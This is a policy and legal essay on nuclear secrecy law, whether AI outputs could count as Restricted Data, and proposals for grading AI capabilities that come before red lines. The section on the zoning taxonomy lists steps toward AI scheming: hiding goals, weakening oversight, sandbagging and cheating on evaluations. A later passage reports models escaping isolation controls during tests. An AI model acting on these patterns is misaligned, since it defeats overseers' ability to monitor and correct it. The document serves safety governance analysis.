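The private researchers who worked on centrifuges and laser enrichment had found something new, but a person can also produce a nuclear secret just by combining public facts.

### Association and compilation

The Department of Energy (DOE) recognises two ways this can happen. In an association, two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. In a compilation, many unclassified items, often similar, become sensitive through their "selection, arrangement, or completeness".

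Suppose a trade journal lists the parts of a plant that produces nuclear material, and a customs record shows that the plant's owner replaces component K most urgently. Neither document reveals that component K determines whether the plant runs well, but a reader who has both can work it out, which makes the pair an association. A compilation might be a folder of two hundred published articles about such plants, which an expert has picked from thousands and put in the order a builder would need them. Every article is in a library, but the folder is still very useful to the builder because the expert's selection shows which articles to trust.

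Executive Order 13526 has a similar rule for national security information, but it also requires that the set reveal a relationship that the individual items do not.

A rule about single facts can list them, but a rule about compilations has to specify what makes a set more dangerous than its parts, who may decide that a set qualifies, and what happens to the parts afterwards. Under DOE's rule, a trained classifier can classify a compilation of Restricted Data only if a classification guide has a topic that covers it. Otherwise the decision goes to the Director of the Office of Classification. The rule applies to the document that holds the set, so the separate items can stay in circulation.

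A document classified by compilation is harder to mark than one that contains a classified association. When a document contains a classified association, its author can mark the paragraphs that supply the associated facts. Nobody marks individual paragraphs in a document classified by compilation, presumably because no single paragraph is the secret. DOE also encourages authors to move classified passages into a separate addendum so that the public can read the rest, but a compilation may have no classified passage to move.

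The rule sets no minimum size for a set. The items must add "sufficient value" together, and an official judges whether they do. Somebody who adds one article a week to a folder of public articles could eventually make the folder classified, even if none of the articles contains a secret.

### The Nth Country experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, tried to find out how far a bomb designer could get with public knowledge alone. Four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then, and officials worried about which country would be next, which they called the "Nth country".

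The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes them as having little or no experience of nuclear physics. They were to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations, even if it built only a few.

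Records published by the National Security Archive in January 2025 describe the rules. The physicists could use only open literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical support, and had to avoid any contact with classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have told them they were on the right track.

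The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" the following April. They learned the outcome only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapon designer, told them the device would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

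One team's success cannot show how many others would have succeeded. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) that a design on paper is also a long way from a weapon. According to the laboratory's report, the main expense would have been producing the nuclear material, in plants that would have cost about $60 million and employed several hundred people.

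The physicists named two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They had the large technical literature published since 1945, and they knew that a bomb could be built. A bare capability result gives a rival the second kind of information.

Although the team used no secrets, its members held Q clearances from the beginning, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data. When Dobson and Selden toured government agencies to describe their work, the only unclassified facts about it were that they had used open sources and that they had succeeded. DOE still withholds the bibliography of the published works they consulted. The list is a compilation by selection, because it shows which works, out of everything in print, two successful designers found useful.

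Officials have found it hard to apply this reasoning consistently. The Archive accepts that weapon design information deserves special protection, but it has appealed the cuts in one of the reports because DOE may have removed details it had already released in another.

### The *Progressive* case

Unlike Dobson and Selden, Howard Morland neither worked for the government nor accepted its rules. He was a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. In 1978 and 1979 he spent about six months visiting weapon plants with DOE's permission, interviewing employees and reading public sources, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland and his editors believed that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons, and they wanted to show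 that secrecy protected little.

According to Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), DOE received a copy of the article on 27 February 1979 from the managing editor, Samuel Day, who asked the department to check its technical accuracy. DOE's director of classification and an assistant secretary decided that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data. On 2 March the assistant secretary met the editors, told them that publication would violate the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

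Government lawyers conceded that some of the information was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". They also claimed the power to classify and censor public material if someone had combined it into a form that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country.

The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same information, and that other countries had it or could get it. A physicist at one of DOE's laboratories swore that any competent colleague could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry. But Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the manuscript.

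On 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until the court can decide the case fully. To get it, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and that publication would do irreparable harm.

Warren found that the article contained concepts that were not public. He also found that Morland had added something to the public facts by recognising which ones mattered, asking the right questions and guessing well. Only the second finding concerns compilation. Because Warren also relied on the first, his opinion does not establish whether he would have stopped an article made up entirely of published facts.

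Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that would take a large industry and a group of skilled scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys". He considered that enough for an injunction because of what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This argument depends almost entirely on the size of the harm rather than its probability. Applied generally, it would justify suppressing any information remotely connected to a catastrophe.

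Warren seems to have been uncomfortable with his decision. Before issuing the injunction, he offered the parties a panel of five mediators: two weapon scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Mediation was voluntary, and at least one side refused it.

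### Why the case ended without a ruling

The lawsuit began to reveal the secret. In April, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn that the government's sworn statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland's account was substantially correct, which nobody could have established from public sources. DOE classified their letter, but Parker's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (2009) reports that seven newspapers published it.

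The magazine's side then found two government reports on weapon design in the public part of the Los Alamos library. Warren still refused in June to lift the injunction, because officials had declassified the reports by mistake.

The government finally lost control of the information through a hobbyist, a California computer programmer named Chuck Hansen. He had once run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, which would be won by the first entrant whose design DOE classified. Hansen had noticed that when officials classify a guess, the guesser learns that it is probably right. In August 1979 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing what he had worked out from public sources. DOE declared the letter classified and obtained an order against one newspaper, but another, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September.

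Government lawyers then asked the courts to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), "DISMISSED". *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, and a year after the dismissal the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

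No appeals court therefore decided whether the Act covers a private person's synthesis of public facts. Parker considers Warren's opinion still a precedent for classification decisions. Other judges can draw on it, but they don't have to follow a trial judge's preliminary order.

### Could an AI model's output be Restricted Data?

Language models select and combine published material, as Morland did, but much faster. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to the results.

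Zhang and Henderson start from the born-secret reading, under which it does not matter who produced the data or how. They add an idea from the *Progressive* case, that a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data. A model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear weapon may therefore be communicating Restricted Data, even if all its training material was public. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability in such a case.

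They make a more tentative argument about weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the public can retrieve nuclear information embedded in them, the model, or perhaps only the relevant part of its weights, might be secret from the moment of training. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's outputs, so in that case perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

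DOE's definitions give the argument about weights some support. Classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which could describe a file of weights. But it is unclear how much work a user can have to do before the weights no longer count as containing the secret. DOE classified Dobson and Selden's design and their reading list, but the published works they read stayed public because the physicists had needed years of effort to turn them into a design. A model that recites a design on request resembles their report, while one that helps an expert reach a design over months of questions is more like a library with a capable colleague in it.

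#### The official determination

Even if an output fits the definition of Restricted Data, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can formally classify privately generated information. In 1979 two lower-ranking officials decided that Morland's article was Restricted Data, but their decision would not be enough under the present rules. DOE does not appear to have announced a formal classification decision about an AI model.

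On the born-secret reading, a private model's outputs can be Restricted Data without any official decision to classify them, but on DOE's later view they are not Restricted Data until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs such a decision.

Developers may have a duty before then, though. The regulation applies to any person, including a company, who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Anyone who intends to publish material that potentially contains such data must first have DOE review it. Read literally, this covers a company that suspects its open-weight model contains weapon information. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the duty against someone with no government contract or clearance, since the government's power over private work has been in dispute since 1947.

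#### Intent

The Act's criminal provisions also depend on the discloser's state of mind. To violate them, a person must communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way. Because the provisions apply to persons, the question when a model discloses such data is what its developer or user intended or knew.

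Zhang and Henderson think that the "reason to believe" standard may be easy to meet. On their reading, Warren treated it as met once the government showed that the article could do harm. They add that AI companies have publicly predicted such dangers. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models with real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

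The comparison with Morland's editors is weaker than this suggests. The editors had the article, and DOE had told them before the lawsuit which law they would be breaking and why. A developer normally hasn't seen the output in question. A general forecast about future models is also poor evidence that the developer expected particular data to reach someone hostile. The case against a developer would be much stronger if it had released a model unchanged after government testers showed it that the model revealed weapon information.

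That discourages testing. A developer who tests a model with the government acquires knowledge that could later make it liable, while one who avoids testing can say it had no reason to believe anything. A government that wanted early reports of capability results would have to ensure that sending them did not increase a company's legal risk.

The argument that outputs can be Restricted Data is therefore fairly strong as a reading of the definition, but much weaker as a prediction that the government could punish a developer, and weaker still for weights. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, uses the Act more cautiously, as a precedent for classifying AI research.

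Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that controlling information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and by their account the government classified his work. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can do the same, it may be better to control later steps. The Livermore experiment partly supports them, because the physicists' design would have been useless to a country without the nuclear material.

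### Anthropic's work with the government

An AI company cannot easily find out on its own whether a model's answer is a nuclear secret. DOE's classification guides are not public, and people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or correct what they see in the open literature. Day faced this problem when he asked DOE to check Morland's article, because an honest reply would itself have been sensitive.

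Anthropic approached the problem by having cleared experts test its models. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to give out dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that November that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders learned even less than they had about the Livermore experiment, where they at least knew the outcome.

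According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, after a year of testing the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, so the company could use it outside the secure environment. Writing such a list is delicate because the warning signs show what the experts consider important, much as the Livermore bibliography would.

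Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations automatically. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic revised the system in response.

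In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed account for all the errors, which were 3.8% of the total. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Nearly all real users are harmless, so that error rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

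The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show they were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

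Reviewing conversations together could in principle also reveal a user who had split a dangerous request into innocent questions. Anthropic's published figures do not measure this.

A political dispute has since complicated the partnership. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a disagreement over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). DOE responded that it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

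### What developers can ask DOE

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and to explain how developers should test for them. They are most concerned about open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and about AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. They argue that a few large companies may manage with private conversations, but smaller ones need a clear procedure.

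DOE does not appear to have published such guidance. As of July 2026, its rules on private information, compilation and review before release do not mention AI. A developer can send the Director of the Office of Classification a question about the policy, and the Director tries to answer within 60 days. But a developer needs some idea of what might be secret before it can ask a useful question.

### Why item-by-item review misses a compilation

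Suppose a company reports four capability results to a government office over a year. Its model can find obscure technical papers, spot errors in published measurements, plan a long series of calculations and keep a project going for months. All four skills are useful in ordinary science, and none is close to a red line. An official who graded the results one at a time would let them all circulate, even though together they cover roughly the skills that Dobson and Selden needed at Livermore.

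An official who saw all four results together might notice this. For that, companies would have to report harmless results as well as worrying ones, and the office would have to keep them in one place. Its files would then be a compilation, because they would show which ordinary skills add up to a dangerous one. If four companies had each found one of the skills, only the office could see the combination.

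The official would also need to know which combinations to look for. Pistillo and Stix's zoning taxonomy would not supply them, because it ranks each precursory capability separately, by its distance from a red line.

By the time the fourth result arrived, the company might already have published the other three. The official could then restrict only the fourth, even though it was no more dangerous than the others.

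## Proposals for grading AI capabilities before a red line

Pistillo and Stix wrote in a footnote that a fuller version of the zoning taxonomy should link precursory capabilities in a network. Such a network could show which skills depend on others.

Pistillo and Stix were responding to scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who met in Venice in 2024 and asked for "early-warning thresholds" that would show when a model might be close to a red line. A developer could set such a threshold by choosing a lower score on the test used for the red line itself. Pistillo and Stix instead ask which simpler skills the dangerous capability requires.

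### How the taxonomy works

The idea comes from event-tree analysis in reactor safety. Engineers start with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and ask in turn whether each safety system works or fails. Each possible answer adds a branch to the tree, and each path ends in an outcome, from a safe shutdown to a damaged core. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pump fails once in 100 attempts, both should happen about once in 100,000 years, provided the two failures are independent.

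Pistillo and Stix also trace a disaster through the steps that come before it, but their steps are skills that a model gains, and they attach no probabilities to them. Their task is harder than the reactor engineers' in one respect, because nobody designed the route by which a model learns to deceive people, so there are no drawings to work from as there are for a reactor.

The taxonomy treats each of these steps as a "but for" skill, without which the model could not do the dangerous thing. It also treats the steps as causally ordered, so a model cannot have a skill in a zone near the red line without its precursors in the zones further away.

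Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, the steps are:

1. The model can reason about itself and can achieve goals.
2. It can reason that others can affect it, and that it can affect them.
3. It can work out how others oversee it, and that its goals differ from theirs.
4. It can see that it is more likely to succeed if it hides its goals or weakens the oversight.
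5. It can act covertly, for instance by understating its abilities or by pretending in tests to share its developers' goals.
6. It can do this even under strong oversight.
7. It can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

A model cannot reason about the need to undermine oversight, for example, unless it can first reason that people have some power over it. Pistillo and Stix offer the list only as an illustration and expect others to refine it.

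AI companies had already made partial lists like this. By 2024 Anthropic had named eight simpler precursors to a model that could operate autonomously, including accumulating resources, exploiting weaknesses in software and deceiving people. OpenAI's list for autonomy included problem solving, understanding programming and self-replication. Pistillo and Stix object that company policies cover only some of the early warnings, and that the thresholds in them are levels of ability that need not depend on one another. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so nobody can compare them.

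### When to share a result, and with whom

In 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to share details of their risk assessments with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but the commitments did not specify what they would share or when. Pistillo and Stix make four recommendations to fill that gap.

The first proposal is that a developer should report a precursory capability as soon as its own tests reveal it, before releasing the model. The precedents cited are other industries that must disclose performance figures before a sale or a licence. A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant must state the plant's maximum power, and manufacturers of lasers and X-ray machines must publish similar figures. The comparison is loose, because those figures describe a finished product, while a precursory capability may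 turn up in a model still in training.

The second recommendation is to send the reports to a government AI safety institute. These institutes employ people who can judge the results, and they do not compete with the companies. Most of them also have no power to punish anyone, which matters because a company may keep quiet if its report could become evidence against it. The European Union's AI Office is an exception, since it can investigate companies and order them to change their models. For such cases, Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who receive reports from the staff who enforce the law, or protecting companies that report in good faith from liability. They also point to the EU's cartel rules, under which the first company to come forward with enough evidence pays no fine.

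Thirdly, the institute should protect each result more strictly the closer the capability is to a red line. This assumes that nearness is a good guide to how much harm disclosure would do. Pistillo and Stix do not assign a classification level to any zone, but they note that governments can also restrict access within a level through "special access programs". These resemble the Sigmas that the Department of Energy (DOE) uses for nuclear weapon data.

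The fourth recommendation is that institutes in different countries should warn each other when a model reaches a listed precursor, if the recipient can keep the information safe. They could use what intelligence agencies call a tearline, a portion of a secret report that gives its substance without revealing sources or methods. An American institute might tell its British counterpart that a model can now hide its abilities in tests, without saying how the evaluators discovered this. There is some precedent for such exchanges, since the British institute shared its test results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American one under a 2024 agreement.

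### From reports to safeguards

A report gives others time to act but does not oblige the developer to do anything. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, attaches obligations to the same steps.

In frontier safety policies, AI companies name dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to adding safeguards, or to stopping, if a model reaches them. Critics whom Pistillo cites say that the thresholds are vague, the range of risks is too narrow, and compliance is hard for outsiders to verify. One OpenAI threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently.

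Pistillo would replace these thresholds with precursory capabilities. Standards bodies would break each dangerous capability into an agreed list of precursors, and companies would commit to testing for them. At set points in a model's development, a company would also have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. If the model had a listed precursor, the company could argue that the model still lacked the dangerous capability itself, or that the company had it under control. If neither argument was convincing, the company would pause development or release.

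It is unclear which precursors should trigger a pause. Pistillo wants companies to identify those "presumed to pose unacceptable or intolerable risks" without protective measures, but Pistillo and Stix had defined a red line in almost the same way. A precursor that meets this description is therefore just an earlier red line, and companies have little reason to pause at any other precursor. The proposal makes most sense for the last precursors before a dangerous capability, where a company might pause because the capability could arrive before its next round of tests.

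Pistillo lists several objections to the idea. Researchers may not understand capabilities well enough to break them down, and experts may never agree on which precursors lead to catastrophe. The work may also be too slow. An international standard usually takes about three years, while OpenAI's first safety policy, published in December 2023 when GPT-4 was the latest public model, was out of date within about a year. By then OpenAI's newer models had shown dangerous capabilities, such as scheming, that the policy did not cover. Writing better definitions of the existing thresholds might be easier.

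Pistillo replies that companies could begin with the precursors experts already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and leave the formal standard for later. This is reasonable for a list that governs reporting, because a harmless skill listed by mistake would only lead a company to send an unnecessary report. The same mistake in a list of triggers could halt a project, so companies would have a strong motive to keep doubtful precursors off it.

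### Are precursors necessary?

The strict "but for" claim fails even in the bank vault example. Pistillo and Stix write that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without them. That makes the skills useful but not necessary, since a thief could bribe a guard instead of picking the lock.

If a dangerous capability requires a particular skill, a developer can rule out the capability with one simple test showing that the model lacks the skill. If the skill only helps, its absence makes the capability less likely but does not rule it out, because the model may achieve the same result another way.

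Misuse weakens the claim further, because a user has skills too. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 safety report which found that several AI labs had restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The labs were worried about what a model adds to a person's abilities. A person may be able to perform a step that the model cannot, so the model may not need every skill it would need when working alone.

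If skill A is necessary for skill B, no model should pass a good test of B and fail a good test of A. Evaluators could check this by running both tests on many models. They should expect exceptions wherever a chain of prerequisites reflects how people learn, because language models acquire skills in a different pattern. For example, a model may solve a hard mathematical problem and then misread a simple diagram.

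The taxonomy would still be useful if most of its steps were helpful but not necessary. A model that had gained five of seven helpful skills would deserve more attention than one that had gained two. But the zones would then indicate the strength of the evidence, not the number of steps left, so a result in an early zone would give no assurance that the red line was far away.

### Do they arrive in order?

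Even a strict causal order does not guarantee a warning. A necessary skill cannot appear after the capability that depends on it, but the two can appear together. If a developer tested its models every three months and a model in training gained a new step every month, each round of tests would find three new steps at once. If the third was the dangerous capability, the developer would learn of it at the same time as its last two precursors.

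How much warning the taxonomy gives therefore depends on the order of its steps, how often developers test, and how fast their models improve. Herzog and colleagues observe that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Faster reporting would shorten that delay, but only more frequent testing could detect each step separately when models reach them in quick succession.

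General skills cause a different problem because they belong to many chains at once. "Can achieve goals" is a precursor to nearly everything anyone wants a model to do, and following a spy novel takes much of the reasoning in the first four steps towards scheming.

The same skill can be a distant precursor in one chain and a red line in another. Anthropic once listed the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities as a simpler precursor to autonomy. Herzog and colleagues describe how the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. An official who looked only at the autonomy chain would have graded that ability far too low.

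Tests of general skills can still screen out weak models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets a General Capability Threshold in its template *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, using ordinary benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming. A model stays below the threshold only if it underperforms on all of them. Such a model is unlikely to have a specific dangerous skill, so a small developer might be able to skip more specialised tests.

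A high score on a general benchmark, however, does not show how dangerous a model is. The template's example scores were also meant to fall below the best results of early 2024, which leading models passed long ago. A screen like this can separate small models from frontier models, but it cannot rank the frontier models, which are the most likely to approach a red line.

### Can tests detect each step?

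Testing for several precursors should give developers several chances to notice a danger. If a dangerous capability has four precursors, each test misses its precursor one time in five, and the misses are independent, then all four tests will miss only once in 625 attempts.

But the tests may all miss a capability for the same reason. If the evaluators give a model poor tools or unclear instructions, it may fail every test. A model could also fail every test by deliberately hiding its abilities, which is one of the later steps towards scheming. The tests for scheming therefore become least reliable as the model nears the red line. This is a good reason to test for the early steps, while a model probably cannot yet hide them.

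A failed test is weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a passed one. A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or more time. Underestimates like this make a model look further from the red line than it is.

Good tests do not yet exist for some important dangers. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists metrics for recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) and loss of control among the things that "do not yet exist". Even without these metrics, loss of control already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*.

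Where tests exist, some companies run more of them than others. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore report different precursors, and the company that tested more would look more dangerous.

Tests can also reveal a skill that nobody was trying to measure. OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. An evaluator using a fixed list of precursors would need somewhere to report such a result.

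The position of the red lines is also uncertain. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of regulatory gaps. Governments and companies agree more about what the red lines should cover than about where to draw them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the capability thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI match the catastrophic risks in a Chinese standards committee's framework: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Until a line is drawn, an evaluator cannot say how far a model is from it, but may be able to say which of two models is closer.

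### The companies' own thresholds

Companies already grade models against their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that they set thresholds at which particular capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". When a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it restricts what users can do with the model and guards the model's weights more closely, but this does not make the finding itself secret.

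These proposals grade capability because it is easier to measure than risk. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well others can defend themselves, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk.

As of November 2025, Anthropic's policy had thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that can do AI research autonomously. An earlier version, from 2024, included a margin of safety by requiring the company to attest in a report that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold before keeping it under its existing safeguards. Like the zoning taxonomy, this required a judgment about nearness, but the company made it for the whole model and did not have to name the steps between the model and the threshold.

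OpenAI also sorts dangers into categories. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). In November 2025 it had three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its "research" categories, for further work, included nuclear and radiological weapons and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The two lists separate subjects, not degrees of capability, so a model's first small step towards a cyberattack falls under a tracked category, while a much larger step towards a nuclear weapon would fall under a research category.

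OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks when the company released it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely, monitored conversations with classifiers and took action against users' accounts.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Tracked Capability Levels as well as Critical ones. This gives Google the most explicit second grade of the three companies, though it applies to the model, as the other companies' grades do.

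None of these policies requires a complete account of how a capability develops. For example, a company can decide that a model has become too helpful to a novice without knowing which skills made it so helpful. The thresholds are therefore easier to use than a full set of zones, but they give outsiders less time to prepare.

### A draft treaty that grades research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted an international treaty that would intervene much earlier. The draft is on the website If Anyone Builds It, with notes that discuss the Atomic Energy Act and the *Progressive* case.

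Article VIII of the draft creates a category called Restricted Research, which covers five subjects:

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they would improve capabilities or efficiency
- methods of training models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

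A division of a new international agency would sort all such research into two tiers, Controlled and Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it. They would prohibit anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing Banned Research.

Like Restricted Data, this category depends on subject rather than proven harm. It would cover a new approach to AI as soon as someone began to study it, before anyone knew whether it worked. In some ways it goes further than the Act. Restricted Data is a category of information that a company can work with if it has the right permit, whereas the treaty would ban the work altogether.

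The draft also makes the boundaries easier to move. The division could interpret the categories, change their definitions and shift research between the tiers, on its own initiative or at the request of researchers, organisations or governments. Congress, by contrast, has kept the words "all data" in the Act while officials have narrowed their effect through regulations. Flexible boundaries would suit a field that changes quickly. According to one of the notes, AlphaGo, among the best AI systems of 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages by which developers now build models. But researchers would have to plan multi-year projects under rules that the division could change partway through.

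The draft treaty would not replace a system for grading capability results, because measuring what a model can do is not one of the five subjects. An evaluator who discovered that an existing model could plan a cyberattack would not obviously have done Restricted Research, while an engineer who made training slightly cheaper would have. The treaty restricts the work that produces new capabilities, so it depends little on predicting the order in which they will arrive, but it also restricts a great deal of research that might never lead to anything dangerous.

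### Hazard levels for AI models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is a short, unsigned policy proposal from November 2026. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick", while nuclear facilities have hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards.

Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, DOE's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of hazard levels for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. A model at a higher level would need stronger safeguards. The scheme grades models, as the companies do, but the government would set the levels.

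This scale is modelled on nuclear safety, not nuclear secrecy. DOE categorises a nuclear facility by how far an accident's harm could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only nearby. The categorisation can begin with the type and quantity of radioactive material in the building, which staff can measure. An AI model has no comparable inventory, so its hazard level would depend on the same evaluations that the zoning taxonomy needs. Six months is very little time to develop the missing evaluations for loss of control.

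A hazard scale also does little to grade a skill that is harmless alone. A nuclear facility with too little material to hurt anyone falls below the lowest category, and a model with only a few distant precursors to a dangerous capability would presumably rank at the bottom of the AI scale.

However, the proposal would give the government early information in another way, by placing teams of federal examiners inside the leading AI companies. The examiners would have full access to the companies' models and facilities, and would review safeguards while the companies were still building each model. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories in a similar way. Examiners could see a precursory capability when the company did, before anyone had decided that it belonged on a list.

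The examiners' access would make the handling of information more important, because a team that moved between companies would know which skills each had found. The proposal has rules for companies that conceal risks, including civil liability, but none for what examiners may share or with whom.

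## How US agencies and AI companies handle capability results in 2026

US officials already see many capability results before the public does, usually because an AI company chose to share them. The government has not published a scheme for grading these results. It relies on testing agreements, a framework it will not disclose, and private requests to the companies.

### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the NIST release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

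By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what it can do. A test of the finished product might show only that the model refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where an expert can judge an answer against information the developer is not allowed to see.

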